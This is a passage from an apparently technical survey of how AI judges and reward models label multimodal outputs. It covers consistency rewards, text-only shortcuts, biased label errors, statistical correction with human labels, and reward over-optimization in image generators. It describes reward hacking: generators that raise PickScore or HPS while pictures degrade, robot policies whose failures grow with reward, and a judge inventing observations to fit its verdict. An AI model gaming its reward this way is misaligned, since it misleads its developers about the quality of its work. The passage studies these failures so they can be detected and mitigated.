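The order helps even without training. On samples of 500 pairs, it raised the underlying Qwen3 model's accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% for edited images and from 53.4% to 55.1% for visual reasoning, though the second gain is small enough to be due to chance.

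During GRPO, MJ1 receives a reward of up to 0.2 for following the format, 1 for preferring the right answer, and 1 for a consistent verdict. To check consistency, the training system swaps the two answers along with MJ1's notes on them, deletes the evaluation and scores, and has MJ1 write those parts again. The verdict is consistent if MJ1 still prefers the same answer after the swap. Before Kumar and colleagues added the consistency reward, the judge chose the first answer about twice as often as the second, although each was correct half the time. Afterwards it chose them about equally often.

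A judge can pass the swap test without looking at the picture, for example by always preferring the more detailed answer. MJ1's incentive to look comes from the reward for correct choices on pairs where the text doesn't give the answer away, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the training data must include such pairs. They also concede that a judge could invent observations that fit its verdict, which they call "consistency theater".

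They tested how pictures affected the untrained model's consistency, using the correct pictures, pictures from other examples, and blank ones. Verdicts were most consistent with the correct pictures and least consistent with the wrong ones. This suggests that the model's observations affected its verdicts, since accurate notes about the wrong picture conflicted with the answers' claims.

On Hu and colleagues' benchmark, training raised the model's accuracy by about 20 points on generated images and 19 on edited ones. These two areas supplied 50,000 of the 70,000 training examples. Kumar and colleagues do not report training without the fixed order or without the consistency reward, so it is unclear how much each contributed. They also did not test whether a plausible explanation would still mislead MJ1.

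### How text shortcuts get into a reward model

A reward model can learn to ignore pictures even when every label is correct. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models, each on one of three collections of preference pairs about pictures. With the pictures, average accuracy was 91.4% on new pairs from the same collection and 68.1% on pairs from the other two. Removing the pictures at test time lowered the first figure by only 2.8 points.

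In the POVID collection, for example, the rejected answers are correct answers with hallucinations added, and the additions often describe things the question didn't ask about. A model trained without images could identify the rejected answer 99.5% of the time, apparently by learning to penalize irrelevant description.

Li and colleagues train a second, text-only reward model alongside the main one and use it to decide how much each pair should count:

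weight = text-only model's loss / (text-only model's loss + main model's loss)

If the text-only model has a loss of 1.2 on a pair and the main model has a loss of 0.4, the pair gets a weight of 0.75. If the losses are 0.1 and 0.3, it gets 0.25. Pairs that can't be judged from the text alone therefore have more influence. Accuracy rose to 78.5% on the other collections and fell by about one point on the original ones.

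The reweighted reward model was also better at choosing answers. On one benchmark of open-ended questions about pictures, a vision-language model scored 73.3 without selection. Its score fell to 69.6 when the ordinary reward model trained on POVID picked the best of 64 answers, and rose slightly to 73.8 when the reweighted version did. GPT-4o did the scoring, so these figures depend on another AI judge.

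### What to show the judge, and what to test first

For a question with a short, checkable answer, a developer can withhold the explanation from the judge that decides whether the answer is right, and have a separate judge assess the explanation if its quality matters. This is safer than showing one judge both. When Cai and colleagues merged the answer and explanation into a single response, as in ordinary preference labelling, explanations raised six judges' ratings of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 instead of about 0.14. But the judges also rejected more right answers when they didn't see explanations.

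When the output is itself a description, there is no separate explanation to remove, but the judge can still check one claim at a time without the surrounding argument. It can also record what is in the picture before it reads the answers. The developer should show the judge the image without any boxes or arrows the policy has added, at least until the judge has made its own observations.

Asking the judge to check for visual grounding is sensible but may not be enough. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instructs its judge to classify an answer as ungrounded if a model could have produced it without seeing the picture. That test would catch a generic reply, but it might miss an invented detail, such as a name on a park bench, because the detail sounds as if it came from the picture.

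Before labelling a whole collection, a developer can run the judge on a few hundred pairs with the real pictures and again with blank ones. If its agreement with people hardly changes, the judge is probably basing most of its labels on the text. Pairs that differ only in one visible detail are a stricter test, since the judge can't choose between them by how fluent the writing is. For a judge that will score single answers, the developer can add plausible explanations to answers known to be right or wrong and report the rejection rate for each group. With 100 wrong answers, a rejection rate near 40% is uncertain by about plus or minus 10 points, so small differences between judges could be due to chance.

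A developer can check the finished labels by training a text-only model on some of them and measuring how well it predicts the rest. A high score means that a reward model could learn to predict the labels without using the pictures. The developer can reduce this risk by adding pairs where the text alone doesn't reveal the better answer, or by giving such pairs more weight. A high score doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, because inaccurate answers may also be badly written.

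## What training does with the labels' errors

Random errors in the labels weaken the training signal, while consistent errors can push the policy in the wrong direction. The agreement rate doesn't distinguish between the two. In several studies of image generators, a judge's score rose during training while the pictures got worse or more alike.

### Random errors and consistent ones

Suppose people prefer picture A to picture B with probability p, and a judge reproduces their choices except that it flips each label at random with probability e. A label favours A if people prefer A and there is no flip, or if they prefer B and there is one:

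chance that the label favours A = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

If p is 0.8 and e is 0.2, the result is 0.68. A still wins most of the labels, as it would for any e below 0.5.

Random label errors shrink the score gap between two outputs. In the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of 0.8 means a score gap of 1.39, but an error rate e of 0.2 lowers the preference to 0.68 and the gap to 0.75. For close pairs, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2e, here 0.6. The best policy depends on the score divided by β, so a developer can undo much of the loss by lowering β from 0.1 to 0.06. More labels also help, because random errors average out. For close pairs, matching the precision of clean labels takes about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many.

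Now suppose the judge makes no random errors but scores each picture as its true quality plus half its gloss. Picture A has a quality of 2.0 and no gloss. Picture B has a quality of 1.4 and a gloss of 2, so the judge gives it 2.4. People prefer A with probability 0.65, but the judge prefers B with probability 0.60. Extra labels only make the reward model more reliably score B above A. If the starting model is equally likely to draw either picture and β is 0.2, the best policy under the judge's scores draws B 7.4 times as often as A (e^(0.4/0.2)). Under people's scores, it would draw A 20 times as often as B.

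A bias like this can be hard to detect before training. If the starting model's pictures differ in gloss by only 0.2, the bias moves the gap by 0.1 and seldom reverses a preference. Training then makes glossy pictures more common, including some whose gloss outweighs real faults, so the labels' agreement rate measured at the start no longer holds.

Most judges probably make both random and consistent errors, at rates that vary with the kind of pair. GPT-4o's labels, for instance, mostly disagreed with people's preferences when people had chosen the less informative of two answers about a picture. A developer can look for kinds of pair with high error rates by sorting the disagreements by length, amount of detail, colour or the presence of a persuasive explanation. Agreement below 50% in one group is a more serious warning than a mediocre average across all pairs.

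### Whether closer agreement trains a better policy

The direct evidence on text comes from Lee and colleagues, who compared two summarizers but caution that the comparison can't establish a rule. The first was trained on labels from a short prompt, and these labels matched human choices on 76.1% of pairs. The second was trained on labels from a detailed prompt with reasoning, and these matched on 78.0%. Raters preferred the second one's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after adjustment for length. The second beat the baseline 67% to 33%, and the first beat it 63% to 37%.

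That is a large effect for a 1.9-point difference. Small gains in agreement may matter a great deal, as Lee and colleagues suggest. But the prompts may also have produced different kinds of error, since only the detailed one defined accuracy, coverage and coherence.

In the other results, a more accurate reward model did not always train a better policy. The reward model trained on the less accurate labels predicted held-out human choices better (77.9% against 74.2%) but trained the worse policy. The smallest judge's labels produced a reward model with only 66.4% accuracy, yet the resulting policy did almost as well as the one trained on the largest judge's labels, probably because averaging over both orders had left many of the small judge's labels weak instead of wrong.

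Human labels don't prevent over-optimization either. Summaries from both the RLHF and the RLAIF policies often ended in stray full stops or spaces, possibly because the reward models had learned to score such endings higher. Lee and colleagues removed the stray characters before showing the summaries to raters.

### Scores that rise while the pictures get worse

A model's score can improve while its output gets worse. When Lin and colleagues trained their speech model on labels based on perplexity, its perplexity improved but it became worse at recognizing a coherent ending. Image studies have also measured how people rate the output. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 with Flow-GRPO, using PickScore as the reward. The average PickScore rose from 21.70 to 22.82, but people rated the trained model's image quality below the original's.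 When the reward came from a program that checks lettering, the share of text the program read correctly rose from 0.58 to 0.91, but people found the pictures less attractive and lower in quality. Across the study, twelve trained evaluators made 12,000 judgements, scoring aesthetics, match with the prompt and freedom from distortion separately.

The lettering result shows that a reward can be accurate and still cause harm. The program scored the letters correctly but scored nothing else, so the policy could make the rest of the picture worse without lowering its reward.

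Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared several rewards on one generator, Janus-Pro. Training on HPS, a model of human preference, produced vivid, oversaturated pictures and lowered scores for including the right objects. Training on an object detector, or on a model that checks whether the picture matches the prompt, produced plain scenes with centered objects and lowered scores for attractiveness. Under every reward, the generator also drew bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head.

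To see why training didn't remove these faults, Hong and colleagues had people assemble 202 pairs of pictures for the same prompts, one clean and one with a structural fault. Eight existing judges preferred the clean picture between 39% and 68% of the time, counting ties as half. HPS scored 53%, barely better than guessing. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, because it still recognizes a distorted racket as a racket. A judge that can't detect a fault doesn't reward it directly, but it also doesn't penalize the fault when it appears alongside something the judge rewards.

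Over-optimization can also reduce variety without making any single picture look bad. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe generators that produce similar faces, layouts and lighting for quite different prompts. They attribute this to the judge's bias. HPS-v2.1 gives high scores to smooth, glossy pictures even when the prompt asks for minimalism. Their benchmark, DivGenBench, measures the problem with 3,200 prompts divided equally among identity, style, layout and tone.

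Training can reduce the variety of a generator's pictures even when the labels are perfect, because a preference label compares two pictures and doesn't measure the range the generator produces. The generator can raise its average score by drawing its best kind of picture every time. When the judge is biased, the bias determines which kind that is.

There is less evidence on video. When Ji and colleagues trained a prompt-writing model on video scores, an independent measure of motion fell. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of GRPO for generators, write that human annotators often disagree about the same two videos, and that a video reward model trained on their choices can learn superficial shortcuts. SoliReward instead has people judge each video on its own as acceptable or not, then pairs videos made from different prompts so that the reward model has to learn general signs of quality.

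*CriticHack* (2026) trains robot policies with a visual reward model and finds that task success rises while a specific failure also becomes more common. The simulator records both independently of the reward. The reward model's overall accuracy can hide this problem because its errors are concentrated in the cases that training makes more frequent.

### Limiting the policy or adding judges

The usual first remedy is the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. It reduces the effect of wrong labels but doesn't correct the ranking. In the gloss example, raising β from 0.2 to 1 makes the best policy draw B 1.5 times as often as A instead of 7.4 times, but B remains more likely than A at any β. The penalty also slows improvements that people would welcome.

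Mao and colleagues measured this downside alongside those of other methods. Each column shows results from training to improve that column's score, except in the row for combined rewards.

| Training of Stable Diffusion 3 | PickScore | Lettering accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 21.70 | 0.58 |
| Reward alone | 22.82 | 0.91 |
| Reward with a KL penalty | 21.84 | 0.80 |
| PickScore and lettering rewards combined | 21.60 | 0.91 |
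| Supervised fine-tuning on reference pictures | 21.60 | 0.68 |
| Mao and colleagues' method | 22.78 | 0.91 |

With the penalty, the generator kept only an eighth of the gain in PickScore and two-thirds of the gain in lettering. People disliked some of what raised the score, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse pictures, but Mao and colleagues report that these pictures did look worse. They found the penalty hard to tune, since a large β blocks learning and a small one fails to prevent over-optimization. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) adds that common ways of applying the penalty to diffusion models depend on unstable training or noisy gradient estimates.

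More selective penalties may have fewer drawbacks. Liu and colleagues' GARDO mainly penalizes pictures about which the reward model is uncertain, and it gradually updates the reference model. DDRL penalizes the policy for neglecting kinds of picture that are common in real data, which should also protect variety. Its developers tested it using more than a million processor-hours and 10,000 human evaluations.

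Another remedy is to combine judges, which works if they have different biases. If a second judge in the gloss example has no bias toward gloss, the average score for B falls to 1.9, just below A's 2.0. If both judges have the same bias toward gloss, averaging changes nothing. Hong and colleagues found that combining HPS with the object detector made the gains steadier, but the distorted objects remained because neither judge penalized them. Weighting the judges is also difficult. In Mao and colleagues' test, combining PickScore with the lettering reward left PickScore slightly below its starting value.

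ESPER's extra penalties for repetition and unlikely words also target known faults. For images, Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward from about 200 labelled pictures. They used an automatic search to improve the instructions given to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without retraining it, until it could separate clean pictures from faulty ones. The model is asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "no" divided by the total for "yes" and "no". It chose the clean picture in 80% of the test pairs, counting ties as half.

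On WISE, an automatic benchmark, training with HPS alone raised the realism score from the original model's 0.36 to 0.45. Adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. The realism gain from HPS alone means either that HPS training improved the pictures overall despite the distortions, or that the benchmark misses some of the same faults as the judges. People would have to compare the pictures to determine which.

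To encourage variety, a reward must depend on several outputs at once. In DiverseGRPO, another method in Liu and colleagues' survey, a program groups the pictures for a prompt by similarity and gives each picture a bonus inversely proportional to the size of its group. If the bonus is 0.6 divided by the group size, each of 12 near-identical pictures gets 0.05, and a picture unlike any other gets 0.6. The method increased a measure of variety by 13% to 18% at similar quality. However, a large bonus could reward a picture for being odd.

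### Correcting or retraining the judge

Chen and colleagues argue that penalties and combinations of judges mostly change the reward's strength, not its direction, so they adjust the judge instead. They noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt that HPS receives lowers its score for a glossy picture. Since searching for the right word is inefficient, they learn a vector that shifts the prompt's representation inside the judge. They freeze the generator while learning the vector, then train it on the adjusted scores. They report better quality and variety, which human evaluations support. The method corrects biases that can be expressed as such a shift, which may not include the judge's failure to notice a sixth finger.

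Developers can also update judges that learned from older generators' pictures, but this requires new human labels. According to *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025), HPSv3 was updated this way, by training on pictures from newer generators and on real photographs.

Mao and colleagues retrain the judge during training without new human labels. For each prompt, they use another generator, Qwen-Image, to make eight reference pictures, which they assume are good. When the policy's pictures start to score higher on average than the references, they treat this as a sign of over-optimization and retrain part of the judge, PickScore, to rank the references higher. The lettering program can't be retrained, so when it supplies the reward, they add a reward for similarity to the reference pictures.

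The new method kept nearly all the gain in both scores. Evaluators preferred its image quality to Flow-GRPO's 70% of the time with PickScore, and its aesthetics 85.3% of the time with the lettering reward. But some of the original bias remained, and with PickScore the image quality was still lower than the untrained generator's.

Mao and colleagues got better results by replacing the preference model with a small classifier, trained on visual features from the DINO model to tell reference pictures from the generator's. Evaluators preferred the generator trained with this classifier to the original on all three criteria, including 72.4% of the time on aesthetics. Using 200 reference pictures gave about the same similarity to the references as using 1,000.

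The weakness is that the judge now learns to favour whatever the reference pictures have in common. Mao and colleagues use this deliberately to teach the generator an anime style. With ordinary references, the generator may pick up Qwen-Image's habits along with its quality, which again raises the suspicion that AI feedback copies a stronger model. But evaluators preferred its images to those from supervised fine-tuning on the reference pictures more than 70% of the time, for both aesthetics and quality, so the method does more than imitate.

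### Checks that stay out of training

Even with these remedies, developers still need a measurement that training hasn't influenced. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) trains on an aesthetic score and checks the results with CLIPScore, ImageReward and a separate measure of variety. If the training score rises while the others fall, developers can stop training early or return to an earlier version.

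A held-out judge is useful only if its biases differ from the training judge's. When Hong and colleagues trained on HPS, a separate aesthetic score also rose, so a developer who checked only that score would have seen steady progress. The problem showed up in measures of whether the images contained the right objects. Even a well-chosen average can miss a fault, as *CriticHack* found with robots whose success rate was rising.

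People remain the better check, although they are slow and expensive. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (2026), a review of work on diffusion models, points out discrepancies between automated and human evaluations. Mao and colleagues' evaluators could identify the trade-offs because they scored attractiveness, accuracy and image quality separately. With a single overall vote, brighter colours could have masked a loss of quality.

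### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Human labels can also correct the training itself. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, combine a large set of AI labels with a small set of pairs that have both an AI label and a human one. Simply pooling the labels, as Lee and colleagues did without benefit, treats them as equally reliable. Xia and colleagues use the pairs with both labels to estimate how far the AI labels distort the DPO loss, then subtract the distortion:

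corrected loss = average loss on AI labels − average of w × (loss with AI label − loss with human label)

The first average covers the AI-labelled pairs, and the second covers the pairs with both labels. The weight w is 1 if the same model produced the outputs in both sets. Otherwise, w adjusts for outputs that are more common in one set than in the other. If the model behind the AI-labelled set is three times as likely as the other model to produce the first output in a pair and half as likely to produce the second, w is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

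For a single pair, let m be the policy's implied score for output A minus its implied score for B. If both labels favour A, the two losses are equal and the correction is zero. If the judge chose B and the person chose A, the correction is m, because −log sigmoid(−m) + log sigmoid(m) = m. Subtracting m from the loss lets training lower the loss by raising A's score relative to B's. Across many pairs, corrections for random disagreements in opposite directions tend to cancel out, while corrections for a consistent bias toward glossy outputs add up and steer the policy away from gloss.

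The correction has no lower limit, so a policy that memorized the few human-labelled pairs could keep reducing the loss without learning anything general. Xia and colleagues avoid this in their theory by assuming bounded scores and a set of possible policies that isn't too complex. They also assume that one of those policies can represent people's true scores and that the human-labelled pairs cover the kinds of output that matter. They treat the human labels as correct.

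Under these assumptions, the corrected policy's average true score falls short of the best possible by an amount that grows no faster than:

(1 / (β × ε)) × [√(v/N) + √(v × ν/n) + √ν × error in w]

Here N is the number of AI labels, n the number of human labels, v the complexity of the set of policies, and ν the rate at which the judge and people disagree. The small number ε is a lower limit on the starting model's probabilities and on w. Adding AI labels reduces only the first term. The second term depends on the human labels, but an accurate judge reduces the number needed. Cutting disagreement from 25% to 4% reduces the second term by a factor of 2.5.

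A simpler calculation shows how much the judge's accuracy matters. Suppose people prefer the glossier picture 50% of the time, and a developer wants to estimate that figure. With 500 human labels alone, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. Adding 10,000 AI labels and correcting them reduces it to 1.0 if the judge disagrees with people on 4% of pairs, equally often in each direction. If the judge disagrees on 25%, the standard error is 2.3, no better than with the human labels alone. The best judge in Hu and colleagues' test disagreed with people on about a quarter of image pairs. Those pairs were unusually hard, and training a policy involves more than estimating one average, but the calculation is a reason not to expect too much from correcting a mediocre judge's labels.

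Xia and colleagues propose a second method that doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It directly estimates how often the policy's outputs would beat the starting model's, uses human labels to correct the estimate, and repeats this with new outputs during training. Its main theoretical advantage is that errors in the judge and errors in the weights multiply in the final bound, so if both are small, their product is much smaller. Xia and colleagues prove that the method estimates preferences more precisely than human labels alone, provided that the AI judge's probabilities approach people's as the amount of data grows.

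### What the experiments tested

In most of their experiments, Xia and colleagues simulated AI labels by randomly flipping 40% of the original labels, then restored the correct label for a fifth of the pairs. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini (a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in the last row) preferred the policy's output to a reference answer. These results are for corrected DPO with little randomness in the policy's sampling.

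| Task and source of the errors | Before DPO | Labels pooled | Labels corrected | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 40% flipped | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, 40% flipped | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weaker model | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

With flipped labels, the correction closed about 90% of the gap between pooled and fully correct labels. But random flips are the less dangerous kind of error. Under the formula for random errors, a 40% flip rate reduces a preference of 0.8 to 0.56, which is weak but still in the right direction.

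In the last row, which is more realistic, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters supplied the AI labels and the 30-billion-parameter model stood in for people. The two models agreed on 62.4% of pairs, and the correction closed about 60% of the gap. In a test of the second method on summaries, the two models supplying labels agreed on 78.1% of pairs. The win rate was 77.6% with pooled labels, 79.0% with corrected ones and 84.3% with all labels correct. Giving extra weight to the trusted labels raised the win rate to 82.4%.

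Xia and colleagues compare the correction with training on pooled labels and on fully correct ones, but not with training on the trusted fifth alone. With 40% of the AI labels wrong, that smaller, cleaner set might have done as well as the correction. Models judged all the final outputs, and in the last row the judge was the same model that had supplied the trusted labels.

AI labelling could still save a lot of money. At Lambert's prices, labelling 10,000 pairs by hand costs at least $10,000. Having AI label every pair and people also label a fifth of them could cost about $2,100.

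All of these experiments are on text, and little or no published work appears to have applied the correction to speech, images or video. Hong and colleagues came closest with 200 labelled pictures, but they used them to create an additional judge, not to correct an existing judge's labels. For a diffusion model, w would be hard to calculate because the probability of a finished picture isn't readily available. A developer could avoid the problem by having people label pairs from the current generator, which makes w equal to 1. People would have to label new pairs as training proceeds, because the original generator may produce few of the glossy or distorted pictures that become common later.
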